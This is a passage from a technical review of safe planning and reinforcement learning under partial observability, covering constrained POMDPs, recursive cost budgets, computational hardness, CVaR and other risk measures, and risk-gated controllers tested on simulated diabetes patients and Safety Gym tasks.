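| RockSample, medium | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| RockSample, large | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |
| Three tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |

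CGCP exceeded the budget in at least a third of runs on every problem, so the cave example is not unusual. In the three-tunnel problem, CGCP went through the risky tunnel about half the time even after detecting rocks there, which ARCS never did. The comparison is a little unfair to CGCP, because the percentages measure compliance with a rule that only ARCS was designed to follow. CGCP is designed to keep the average cost over all runs within a limit, and it generally did so, apart from small errors.

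ARCS lost very little reward on the medium RockSample problem and about 40% on the large one. The stricter rule does not account for all of that loss. Ho and colleagues also tested a limit of 1,000, which every policy met, so ARCS should have matched an ordinary POMDP planner. However, on the tiger problem it reached −1.4 in five minutes, while the ordinary planner reached 1.93, and on the medium RockSample problem the figures were 14.9 and 23.9. ARCS is slow because it handles the same belief separately for each budget and does not reuse results from one budget for another.

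A related remedy gives each history its own Lagrange multiplier. Planners that solve large CPOMDPs during operation often use one multiplier for the whole problem. In *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024) found that this makes the search short-sighted. Their method gave safer results on a toy example and two large problems.

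### Is the averaging a fault?

The same objection to average limits predates the cave example and does not depend on hidden states. Moshe Haviv raised it in 1996 with an example that *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) examines in detail. An agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. With probability one half, it enters a region where it has no choices and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise, it chooses between a region that pays \$10 a step and one that pays \$20 a step but where it spends 10% of its time in bad states.

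At the junction, the richer region seems acceptable because 10% is below the limit. But a plan to go there averages $0.5\times 20\%+0.5\times 10\%=15\%$ overall, which is too high. The agent must therefore take the poorer road, even though it knows on reaching the junction that it has escaped the misfortune behind the 20% figure. Averaging makes the agent too cautious here, whereas it made the rover in the cave too bold.

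Chong and colleagues show that a form of Bellman's principle still holds if the limit changes along the way. The limit at Haviv's junction becomes 5%, because $0.5\times 20\%+0.5\times 5\%=12.5\%$, and the poorer road is optimal under that limit. Chong and colleagues' theorem covers long-run averages in a fully observable model, but the same calculation applies to the rover. Its limit becomes 8 after a report of rocks, and entering A is then optimal.

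They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, and explain why with an example of their own. A person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time, on average. If they don't win the lottery and don't buy a yacht, they will be broke 20% of the time. If the probability of winning is $\varepsilon$, the limit that applies after a win is $0.2+0.1/\varepsilon$. For a probability of 1% this is 10.2, or 1,020% of the time, which is no limit at all. The winner may squander everything because winning was so unlikely that what happens afterwards hardly affects the average, not because they are rich.

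This example is worrying for safety if it involves a rare alarm, because a CPOMDP lets the agent do more harm after an alarm that sounds less often. If the rover has an alarm that sounds in 1% of runs, and its expected cost is 2 in the other 99%, the limit of 5 permits an expected cost of $(5-0.99\times 2)/0.01=302$ after the alarm.

Haviv's solution was to require every run to meet the limit, with probability one. This stops the lottery winner from squandering the money, but no policy satisfies the requirement in Haviv's example, because half of all runs end up in the region with 20% bad states whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only the consequences of decisions. In Haviv's example, that means setting a limit for each of the two regions the agent can choose, and none for the region it enters by chance.

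A limit on every run would also be too strict for the cave. No number of clear reports from an imperfect sensor brings the probability of rocks in A to zero, so a rule that damage must never exceed 5 would keep the rover out of A permanently. The recursive budget falls between the two extremes because it averages over what the rover does not know, but not over reports it might have received and did not. It also removes the reversal in the earlier dust-storm example, where a possible storm made a dangerous trip to a crater acceptable. If the rover can see before setting out that no storm has come, the trip exceeds the budget.

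It does not remove Haviv's second difficulty. If the cave had only tunnel A and the rover had to go through it, no action would be within budget after a report of rocks. The planner would therefore find no acceptable policy, even though the expected cost at the start is exactly 5.

A recursive budget can also discourage the agent from checking for danger when checking is optional. Suppose A is worth 12, B is worth 10, and the rover can choose whether to switch on its sensor. If it leaves the sensor off and enters A, its expected cost is 5, which is within budget, and its reward is 12. If it switches the sensor on, it will have to use B half the time, so its expected reward falls to 11. The rover therefore does better with the sensor off. An ordinary CPOMDP doesn't create this incentive, since the rover would enter A either way. Designers who use the recursive model should make essential checks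 compulsory, or set the limit low enough that the agent cannot enter a possibly unsafe tunnel without checking.

Whether the rover's original behaviour is a fault depends on what the limit is for. As with the earlier defence of average limits, the operators of a large fleet with a common stock of spare wheels may want exactly the behaviour the CPOMDP produces. With one rover, there are no other caves to offset a high cost in this one. When the sensor reports rocks, the operators face an expected cost of 8, and the expected cost of 2 under a different report does not reduce it.

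Even then, the recursive budget limits only the expected cost. A rover that enters A after a clear report still has a 20% chance of hitting rocks and incurring a cost of 10, twice the limit. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that some applications will need limits on probabilities or on measures of risk.

### How hard the planning is

Everything so far assumes that the optimal policy can be found, but this is often infeasible even without a cost limit. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning in a known POMDP is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. Later work showed that, for runs whose length grows with the size of the problem, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a tiny fixed fraction of the best reward, again unless P = NP.

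If the number of steps is small and fixed, a planner can list every possible history and work backwards. A short horizon is realistic for some machines, such as a self-driving car, which may need to plan only about ten seconds ahead. But *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (Khonji, Jasour and Williams, 2019) proves that finding the best deterministic policy under a cost limit is NP-hard with only two steps, even if the agent sees the state. The paper focuses on deterministic policies because users of safety-critical systems rarely trust random choices.

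The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items to pack when each has a value and a weight and the bag can carry only so much. In a rover version, the rover first moves to one of many sites at random. There it either drills or does not, and the reward and expected damage from drilling depend on the site. A deterministic policy is a list of sites at which to drill. The best list has the most reward among those whose average damage stays within the limit, and finding it is a knapsack problem.

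The difficulty comes from combining an average limit with a ban on randomisation. If the rover may randomise, for example by drilling at a site with probability 0.4, the problem becomes a linear programme, as it does for CMDPs. A recursive budget also makes this example easy, because each site must then meet the limit by itself and the rover can decide about each one separately.

Khonji and colleagues provide an approximation algorithm for finding a deterministic policy under a limit on average cost. The algorithm rounds the rewards so that only a manageable number of totals are possible. It finds the lowest-cost policy for each total and, among those within the cost limit, picks the one with the highest total. With $\epsilon=0.1$, this policy gets at least 90% of the best possible reward. The running time grows only polynomially with $1/\epsilon$ and the number of histories. Only the reward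 is approximate, so the policy's average cost still stays within the limit.

The number of histories is a problem because it grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions and two observations, there are 42 possible sequences that end in an action within three steps, and about 700,000 within ten.

Khonji and colleagues also show that a limit on the probability of failure, rather than on cost, reduces to the same kind of problem. Their policies may stop before the last step if the risk allowance runs out. This suits an underwater glider that can always float to the surface and wait for collection, but not a vehicle with no safe way to stop. A follow-up, *Approximability and efficient algorithms for constrained fixed-horizon POMDPs with durative actions* (Khonji, 2023), extends the model to actions that take different lengths of time.

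### Learning without a model

A learner also does not know the transition and observation probabilities, so in the worst case the number of steps it needs to find a good policy grows exponentially with the length of the task. For example, if a combination lock opens only after the right sequence of twenty left or right turns, and gives no sign of progress until then, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, sequences to try. When every failed attempt can do damage, a learner cannot safely find a good policy in such an environment.

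Most real environments reveal more about their hidden state than a lock does, so practical methods use a neural network to summarise the history. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to infer a hidden state from camera images and to predict rewards and safety violations from it. A second network estimates future cost, and a multiplier turns this estimate into a penalty on the policy. The method performed competitively on the Safety Gym robots, but there is no proof that its policy will meet the cost limit.

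Proofs are possible with a cruder summary that keeps only the most recent part of the history. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) uses a window of the last $l$ actions and the last $l+1$ observations. It treats each possible window as a state, which turns the CPOMDP into a CMDP with finitely many states that primal-dual learning can solve.

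This works only if old observations stop mattering. The precise condition is called filter stability. It measures the distance between two beliefs, $b$ and $b'$, by the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. When the same action and observation are added to any two histories, the distance between their beliefs must fall to at most $1-\kappa$ times its previous value, for some fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. If $\kappa=0.5$, each step at least halves the distance, and after ten steps at most a thousandth of it remains.

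Under this condition, with rewards and costs between 0 and 1 at each step, Zaccaria and colleagues prove that the expected reward and expected cost of any window policy differ between the simplified model and the real environment by at most

$$\delta(l)=\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\kappa=0.5$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $l=10$, the numerator is about 0.00195 and the denominator is 0.01, so the error is at most about 0.2, or 2% of the largest possible total cost, $1/(1-\gamma)=10$. With $l=4$ the bound is 12.5, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 10.

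A designer can use the bound as a safety margin. If the true limit is $d$, any policy whose cost in the simplified model is below $d-\delta(l)$ also meets the true limit. This works only if some policy has a cost well below the limit and the designer knows $\kappa$. Shrinking the margin requires longer windows, and the number of windows grows exponentially with their length. With five observations and four actions, there are about 800,000 windows for $l=4$ and about 51 trillion for $l=10$.

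Filter stability is a demanding assumption for safety problems. It tends to hold when the state changes quickly and at random, and each observation reveals relatively little about the state. The cave does not satisfy this assumption because the rocks never move. The rover's belief that A is rocky is 0.2 after one clear report and 0.06 after two, a difference of 0.14. If a report of rocks follows in both cases, the beliefs become 0.5 and 0.2, and the difference grows to 0.3. A window that drops the early reports loses information that later reports may not replace.

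Many dangers, such as a cracked part or a fixed trap, are like the rocks in that they do not change during a run. The unknown facts about an environment, which the first section put into the hidden state so that an ordinary POMDP could represent learning, do not change either. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the agent that most needs to remember a warning it received long ago.

### What the learner achieved, and what the guarantee omits

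Zaccaria and colleagues tested their algorithm on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent tries to reach a goal while limiting its time in unsafe cells. It does not see its position and receives only one of five signals: safe, edge, near a hazard, unsafe or goal. Each signal is random 10% of the time, and each move is random 30% of the time. The agent earns 1 for every step at the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for every step in an unsafe cell. With $\gamma=0.9$, the limit on expected discounted cost is about 0.692.

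To find out what was possible, they first gave planners a complete model of the grid. The lower half of the table shows what their algorithm learned after 10,000 rounds.

| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, position hidden, with limit | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Planner, position hidden, no limit | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| Planner, position visible, with limit | 4.162 | 0.692 |
| Learner, latest signal only ($l=0$) | 1.599 | 1.374 |
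| Learner, $l=2$ | 2.750 | 1.023 |
| Learner, $l=4$ | 3.329 | 0.929 |

Among the planners, respecting the limit reduced the reward by 12% when the position was hidden, and hiding the position reduced it by 18% when the limit was in force. An agent that respected the limit and could see its position earned more reward than an unconstrained agent that could not, and incurred about half the cost. On this grid, better sensors would help the operators more than a looser limit. The hidden-position planner was also more careful in some places, moving towards the edge of the grid where the planner that could see its position used the central corridor.

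The learner improved as its window grew, and with $l=4$ it earned nearly as much reward as the planner with the limit, but its cost was 34% above the limit. It had no safety margin in this test because Zaccaria and colleagues did not assume $\kappa$ was known. In a separate test with $l=3$, tightening the limit in the simplified model lowered both the real cost and the reward.

The main theorem of Zaccaria and colleagues bounds the average shortfall in reward and the average excess of cost over the limit, across all the policies that the learner produces in $K$ rounds. Each bound has one term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, one that depends on the window, and one for errors in estimating how good each policy is. According to them, no earlier work had bounded both quantities for a learner in a CPOMDP after a finite number of rounds.

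A bound on the average excess cost again allows individual policies to exceed the limit. If the limit is 1 and the learner alternates between policies with expected costs of 0 and 2, the average excess is zero, although half of the policies have twice the allowed expected cost. Cautious rounds can offset dangerous ones, just as a clear report offset a report of rocks in the cave. An operator gets the average that the theorem describes by drawing one of the stored policies at random for each run, but has no guarantee about the cost of deploying only the last policy.

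The theorem also offers no protection against damage the agent might do while it learns. The algorithm starts with a policy that picks actions uniformly at random and with a multiplier of zero, so its first update is based on reward and not cost. Zaccaria and colleagues name safe exploration and guarantees for the final policy as the next step for this work.

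## Risk: objectives that look beyond the average

A policy that earns 5 in every run has a lower expected return than one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, because the second averages 5.5. Many people would still choose the sure 5. Skalse and Abate use this pair to introduce risk aversion. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives a more extreme pair. One policy earns 10,000 in 1% of runs, the other earns 100 in 99% of runs, and both otherwise earn nothing. Their averages are 100 and 99, so an agent that maximises expected return picks the first policy, even though it earns nothing in 99% of runs.

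A limit on expected cost has the same weakness, because expected cost is also an average. An objective can encode caution about bad runs only if it depends on how returns are spread around their mean.

### Four ways to state an aversion to risk

Economists usually represent caution by having the agent maximise $\mathbb{E}[U(G)]$, where $U$ is a concave utility function that rises more slowly as the return $G$ grows. Common choices are the exponential $1-e^{-kG}$, the isoelastic $(G^{1-k}-1)/(1-k)$, which tends to $\ln G$ as $k \to 1$, and the quadratic $G-kG^2$, which is suitable only where it is increasing. In each case a positive number $k$ sets the degree of caution. For example, maximising the isoelastic utility with $k=0.5$ is equivalent to maximising the expected square root of the return.

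A variance penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which gives the objective $\mathbb{E}[G]-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(G)$. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs, and it has a formula that will be useful later:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\max_z\Big\{z-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,z-G)\big]\Big\}.$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible return.

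Finally, a chance constraint caps the probability of a bad event, such as a collision or a return below some threshold $\tau$. In the second case, the agent maximises expected return among policies with $\Pr(G<\tau)\le\alpha$. The table applies each objective to the opening example.

| Objective | Sure 5 | Even chance of 11 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 5 | 5.5 |
| Average square root of return | 2.24 | 1.66 |
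| Mean minus 0.1 times variance | 5 | 2.48 |
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Return below 1 in at most 10% of runs | allowed | forbidden |

Like the failure limits in the previous section, a chance constraint is a cost limit, with an undiscounted cost of 1 when the bad event first happens. The state must record whatever the event depends on. But the constraint doesn't measure severity, so a return just below $\tau$ counts the same as a catastrophe, whereas CVaR worsens as the catastrophe does.

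### Why a Markov reward cannot bend the return

A designer who wants a concave utility might look for a second reward $R_2$ whose return is a concave function of the return under the original reward $R_1$. Theorem 2 of Skalse and Abate rules this out. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, and the returns $G_1$ and $G_2$ put all trajectories in the same order. A trajectory here is any infinite sequence of states and actions, including those that the environment would never produce. Then there are numbers $a$ and $b>0$ such that

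$$G_1=b\,G_2+a$$

for every trajectory. Such a change is called affine. It shifts and rescales the return, which leaves the agent's attitude to gambles as it was. None of the three standard utilities is affine, so no Markov reward can express them.

A case with one state and two actions shows where the difficulty comes from. Working earns 1 and waiting earns 0. Consider four runs in which the agent works in neither of the first two steps, in the first only, in the second only, or in both, and waits from then on. Their returns are 0, 1, $\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Under any Markov reward, the returns for "neither" and "both" have the same sum as the returns for "first only" and "second only". If the new return is a function $f$ of the old one, then

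$$f(0)+f(1+\gamma)=f(1)+f(\gamma).$$

If $\gamma=0.9$ and $f$ is the square root, the left side is about 1.38 and the right side is about 1.95. The left side is always smaller when $f$ is strictly concave, because a step of work then adds less value if the agent has also worked in the other step.

This calculation works for any positive discount factor. The theorem assumes only that the two returns order trajectories the same way. Skalse and Abate were unsure whether it needed the condition on $\gamma$, but it does need some such condition. For example, if $\gamma=0.1$ and three actions earn 0, 1 and 3 under one reward and 0, 1 and 2 under another, the first step at which two trajectories differ decides their order under both rewards. The orders therefore agree, but the returns are not affine in each other. The condition matters little in practice because designers typically set $\gamma$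 to 0.9 or more.

The result can also fail when restricted to the trajectories that are possible in a given environment. In a tree-shaped environment, where no two paths lead to the same state and rewards stop at the end of each path, a suitable reward can produce any transformation of the return. This works because each state has only one path to it, which determines how much the agent has already earned. Skalse and Abate set this exception aside because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward would produce different behaviour elsewhere. However, storing the history in the state turns any environment into a tree, so state augmentation avoids the theorem's restriction on rewards defined over the original states.

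### A variance penalty and the need for memory

The earlier example of an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 comes from Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number gives a total of exactly 1. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the variance, the second policy is better when

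$$1>1.5-0.25\lambda, \quad\text{that is, when } \lambda>2.$$

Above that penalty, the agent needs to remember the first number.

The policy is also strange for a cautious agent. Always choosing 1 never gives a lower total than choosing the opposite, and half the time it gives a higher one. A variance penalty discourages good surprises as well as bad ones, so an agent that has done unexpectedly well may deliberately seek losses, as Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out. Increasing concave utilities and CVaR do not have this fault. Variance is a poor measure for safety, where only the bad runs matter. It makes more sense in manufacturing, for example when a coating process should leave the same amount of material on every part.

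Variance is also hard to optimise. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that even deciding whether some policy has zero variance is NP-hard. In their construction, half of all runs end at once with a total reward of 0. In the other half, the agent must add or subtract each whole number in a list. The variance is zero only if these runs also total 0, so the agent has to split the numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is a classic NP-hard problem. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that there was still no efficient way to solve the mean-variance problem for total reward over a fixed number of steps.

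### What a running total repairs

For a concave utility, the designer needs to include only the running return and the time in the state, not the whole history. The running return $w_t$ is the discounted reward collected before step $t$. As in the earlier construction for histories, the reward for each step is the change in utility, here $U(w_{t+1})-U(w_t)$, with no further discounting.

The exponential utility is easier to handle. Since $e^{-k(w+G')}=e^{-kw}e^{-kG'}$, past rewards multiply the value of every future by the same positive factor, so they never change which future is best. An algorithm can therefore find the best policy from a modified Bellman equation without tracking the running return. This is consistent with Theorem 2, which concerns how a Markov reward orders all trajectories rather than the information the best policy needs.

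Even with a running total, a reward cannot reproduce a full ranking by mean and variance, as the earlier coin toss between two certain totals showed, or a full ranking by CVaR. At $\alpha=0.5$, a policy with a sure return of 5 has a CVaR of 5. So does a gamble that returns 0 a quarter of the time and 10 otherwise, because the worst half of its runs is split equally between 0s and 10s. If a coin toss chooses between the two policies, the worst half of the resulting runs consists of the 12.5% of all runs that return 0 and another 37.5% that return 5, which gives a CVaR of 3.75. CVaR is therefore not linear in probabilities either.

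Dynamic programming, which works backwards from later states to earlier ones, has a related limit. One version tracks the whole distribution of returns instead of only the mean. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) recounts a proof by Marthe and colleagues that, without a running total, even this version can optimise only expected utilities. The paper then adds a running total, which it calls a stock, and shows that the method can solve a wider class of problems.

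### Optimising CVaR with an auxiliary threshold

Although no reward reproduces the CVaR ranking, an algorithm can still find the policy with the highest CVaR. The formula for CVaR contains a threshold $z$. With $z$ fixed, the agent maximises

$$z-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,z-G)\big],$$

which is the average of a concave utility that penalises only the amount by which the return falls short of $z$. The running total makes this an ordinary problem. The algorithm solves it for many values of $z$ and keeps the best result. For the sure 5 and the gamble on 11 or 0, with $\alpha=0.5$, the best threshold is $z=5$, where the sure option scores 5 and the gamble scores $5-2\times 2.5=0$.

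Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott set out this approach in 2011. It is correct, but the running total is continuous and has no natural bounds, so many researchers considered the approach impractical and looked for a more compact state.

### Why the best plan may not last

A policy that is optimal for CVaR at the start of a run can stop being optimal later. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with $\alpha=0.1$. The agent's first move leads to a return of 2 with probability 0.9 and to a state B with probability 0.1. At B the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

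When the agent plans from the start, the runs through B are exactly the worst 10%, so the CVaR of each plan is its average return at B. This average is 0 for the safe choice and $0.9-0.2=0.7$ for the gamble, so the best plan is to gamble. But if the agent reaches B and applies the same $\alpha$ to the remaining return, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes are all −2, so the agent takes the sure 0 instead.

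Both plans contain the same 90% chance of a return of 2, and removing that shared part reverses the preference. This violates the independence axiom. An agent that maximises expected utility and remembers its running total does not reverse its preferences in this way.

One remedy is to hold the agent to its original plan. In effect, this changes $\alpha$ during the run. In the example, $\alpha$ rises from 0.1 at the start to 1 at B, where the agent maximises its average return. The plan is consistent, but the agent stops being cautious just when it learns it is in one of its worst cases. The rover that drove onto rocks after its sensor had reported them behaved similarly.

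The other remedy is to apply the risk measure afresh at every step to the risk-adjusted value of what follows. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) defines this nested CVaR as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[R_0+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[R_1+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[R_2+\dots\mid s_2]\mid s_1]\mid s_0\big].$$

In the example, the nested value of the gamble at B is −2 and the value of the safe choice is 0, so the agent plans from the beginning to play safe and later does so. The construction also works for risk measures other than CVaR. *Stochastic Approximation for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2018) explains that any measure of risk over time that meets a set of standard conditions can be built recursively from one-step measures.

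Nested CVaR is consistent over time, but its caution compounds with each step. Suppose a disaster happens only if three events occur in a row, each with probability 0.1. Its probability is one in a thousand, so it makes up 1% of the worst tenth of runs, and ordinary CVaR at level 0.1 gives it a weight of 1%. Nested CVaR considers only the worst tenth of outcomes at each step, so it values the whole plan as if disaster were certain. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples, the nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5. An operator who reads "level 0.1" as "the worst 10% of runs" would get a far more cautious agent than intended, and longer runs would make it more cautious still.

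### A popular shortcut that gives wrong answers

Many researchers looking for a more compact state turned to a method that Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015. It starts by rewriting CVaR as the lowest average return that an opponent can bring about by changing the probabilities of the outcomes, without multiplying any of them by more than $1/\alpha$. The method splits the opponent's choice into steps and stores the current risk level in the state in place of the running return. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so a computer can cover the range with a fine grid.

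*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves that this method can produce the wrong answer however fine the grid. In its counterexample, with $\alpha=0.5$, a run begins in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The second state always gives a reward of 10.

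If the agent takes the sure 0, half of its runs return 0 and half return 10, so its CVaR is 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of all runs that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so its CVaR is −14. The correct choice is therefore the sure 0, with a CVaR of 0, but the method computes a value of 4.

The error arises because the method reverses the order of moves. The agent should commit to a policy before the imaginary opponent picks the worst probabilities for it, but the method lets the agent pick its action after the opponent has moved. If the opponent puts a weight of more than 0.6 on the first state, the agent gambles, and otherwise it takes the sure 0. The opponent's best choice against such an agent is exactly 0.6, which yields the value of 4. The risk level in the first state is then also 0.6, and at that level the gamble and the sure 0 both have a CVaR of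 0. The method therefore treats the two actions as equal, although their true values are −14 and 0.

Evaluating a fixed policy by splitting CVaR into steps remains valid, because the agent has no choices left to make. Hau and colleagues suggest that this is why nobody had noticed the problem. A similar method works for value at risk, the threshold below which the return falls with probability at most $\alpha$. But value at risk ignores how far the worst returns fall below the threshold, so it is a weaker safety measure than CVaR. The proof contradicts optimality claims in several papers and affects an application to automated vehicle motion. Algorithms that store the running return are unaffected.

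Godbout and Durand (2025) examined this failure further in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. When a policy depends on the stored risk level, the method can overestimate the policy's CVaR but never underestimate it, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also built an environment in which no single policy of this kind is optimal for every initial risk level, whatever algorithm computes it. They advise practitioners to train a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

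### When the cost so far is hidden

All of these repairs assume that the agent can track its running total. In a POMDP it may not be able to, because the amount an action adds can depend on the hidden state. Suppose a pump's bearing is equally likely to be sound or worn, and the pump's sensors cannot detect which. Each hour of pumping does 10 units of damage if the bearing is worn and none if it is sound. After three hours, the total damage is either 0 or 30 units, and the controller cannot determine which.

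Bäuerle and Rieder (2015) show in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that the controller must track the joint distribution $\mu(s,w)$ of the hidden state and the accumulated cost. The ordinary belief is not enough, even with a separate estimate of past cost. In the pump example, a rule might limit the probability of damage above 35 to at most 0.3. Another hour of pumping takes the damage to 40 if the bearing is worn, which has probability 0.5, so the rule forbids it. A controller that kept two separate distributions and treated them as independent would assign a probability of only 0.25 to a worn bearing with 30 units of past damage, and would keep pumping.

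The update is Bayes' rule with the cost carried along. After action $a$ and observation $o$ at step $t$,

$$\mu'(s',w')=\frac{Z(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,\mu\big(s,\;w'-\gamma^t c(s,a)\big)}{\Pr(o\mid a,\mu)}.$$

Bäuerle and Rieder prove that the original problem has the same optimal policies as a fully observable decision process whose state includes this joint distribution. The result holds for any continuous increasing utility of total cost, under conditions that finite models always meet. A POMDP can therefore express a utility of the return even when the return is hidden. But planning over ordinary beliefs is already hard, and the joint distribution adds a dimension to every belief.

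The problem becomes simpler in two cases. If the cost does not depend on the hidden state, the controller can compute the running total exactly and maintain an ordinary belief over the hidden states alongside it. If the utility is exponential, the controller needs only one number for each hidden state, which combines the probability of that state with the exponential of the costs that may have accumulated on the way there.

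### Planning with a cap on the probability of failure

Chatterjee and colleagues developed the first algorithm for POMDPs that maximises expected return while limiting the probability of a return below $\tau$ to $\alpha$. In principle, adding the time and the running return to the state reduces this to a known problem, in which the agent must avoid certain states with high probability. They found two faults in using the existing algorithm for that problem. It searches only deterministic policies, which can be arbitrarily worse than randomised ones. It also underestimates the risk in parts of the problem it has not yet explored, so if it is stopped early, its policy may exceed the risk limit. In one example with a limit of 2/3, the algorithm would estimate its current policy's risk at 1/4 when the true risk is 3/4.

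Their own algorithm, RAMCP, starts from the opposite assumption, that every run will fail, so its initial upper bound on the risk is 1. It then simulates many runs and stores the histories that end with a return of at least $\tau$, each of which lowers the bound. It builds a small CMDP from these histories, solves it as a linear programme and takes the first action, possibly at random. After receiving a reward, it subtracts that reward from the threshold, divides the result by $\gamma$, sets a new risk limit that depends on the observation, and searches again.

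If the first search ends with an upper bound of $u$, the probability of a return below $\tau$ is at most the larger of $u$ and $\alpha$. When the algorithm detects that it cannot guarantee the limit, it chooses the lowest-risk actions it can find. These properties make it more suitable for safety work than a method that only converges in the long run. But it assumes that the agent can observe its rewards. Chatterjee and colleagues say that if rewards were hidden, the algorithm would have to maintain beliefs over accumulated payoffs, as in Bäuerle and Rieder's construction.

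A chance constraint, like a limit on expected cost, can allow a lot of risk after a rare alarm. RAMCP does not prevent this, because it takes its risk limit for each observation from a plan that only has to satisfy the overall cap.

Planning of this kind can be slow. In *When to Localize?*, Shek, Torshizi and colleagues (2024) study an underwater robot that has to stop work and surface to find out where it is. The robot should surface as seldom as possible while keeping its probability of failure below a limit. An earlier planner took more than 20 minutes to compute a path of 55 waypoints. Shek and colleagues trained a neural network instead, and replaced the limit on probability with a limit on a discounted sum so that they could use a Lagrange multiplier in training. In simulated environments unseen in training, their method's success rate was at least 26% higher than those of the planner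 and an ordinary reinforcement learner, and it was the only method that met the risk limit.

### Estimating the risk of each action

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, do without beliefs altogether. Their controller summarises the last few observations and actions, and a learned model estimates, for each available action, the risk $\hat\rho$ of a safety violation in the near future. Several networks also estimate the action's long-term value. The controller combines the highest estimate $Q^+$ and the lowest estimate $Q^-$ into

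$$Q^{\text{gate}}=(1-\hat\rho)\,Q^+ +\hat\rho\,Q^-.$$

If the networks' estimates for an action range from 4 to 10, the action scores 9.4 at a risk of 0.1 and 8.8 at a risk of 0.2. The controller rules out actions with a risk above 0.25 and takes the highest-scoring action that remains. If every action is above the limit, it takes the least risky one.

Liu and colleagues tested the controller on simulated patients with diabetes. Every three minutes it chose an insulin dose from glucose readings, without data on how much of a meal the body had yet to absorb. The table shows the share of time that patients' glucose was within the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL and the share that it was below. PID is a standard feedback controller, and Safe-PPO is a variant of PPO for safe glucose control.

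| Controller | Adults in range | Adults too low | Adolescents in range | Adolescents too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gating | 82.0% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 11.2% |
| PID | 80.4% | 9.7% | 66.6% | 20.3% |
| PPO | 77.3% | 2.2% | 65.7% | 13.8% |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0% | 1.9% | 66.3% | 13.3% |
| POMDP planner | 74.4% | 11.6% | 56.9% | 10.0% |

Risk gating kept patients' blood sugar in range the longest and needed 144 seconds of computation for the adults, against 1,351 for the POMDP planner. The planner relied on approximate planning, so its weak results are not evidence against POMDPs as a model. However, adults spent about twice as much time with low blood sugar under risk gating as under PPO or Safe-PPO, and low blood sugar can quickly become an emergency. There were only ten virtual patients, and results varied so much between them that risk gating's lead over PID among adults may not be meaningful.

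In two Safety Gym navigation tasks, risk gating earned more reward per unit of cost than any other method. In the first, it earned a reward of 5.39 at a cost of 36.93, compared with 11.37 at 109.87 for PPO and −0.71 at 101.50 for the POMDP planner. In the second, it earned 10.86 at a cost of 106.47, compared with 25.15 at 278.48 for PPO. However, this ratio lets an agent make up for harm by earning more, which a safety limit is meant to prevent. Risk gating exceeded the cost limit of 25 that Ray and colleagues used in Safety Gym by almost 50% in the first task, and its cost was more than four times that limit in the second. Several other methods had lower costs but also earned less.

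Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to set the risk threshold by hand and adapt the inputs to each domain. Limiting the near-term risk of each action also doesn't limit the probability of failure over a whole run to the same level. A controller that acts every three minutes makes 480 decisions a day. If each decision carried an independent 1% risk of a violation, far below the threshold of 0.25, the probability of at least one violation in a day would be above 99%.

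## Rules that must hold over a whole run

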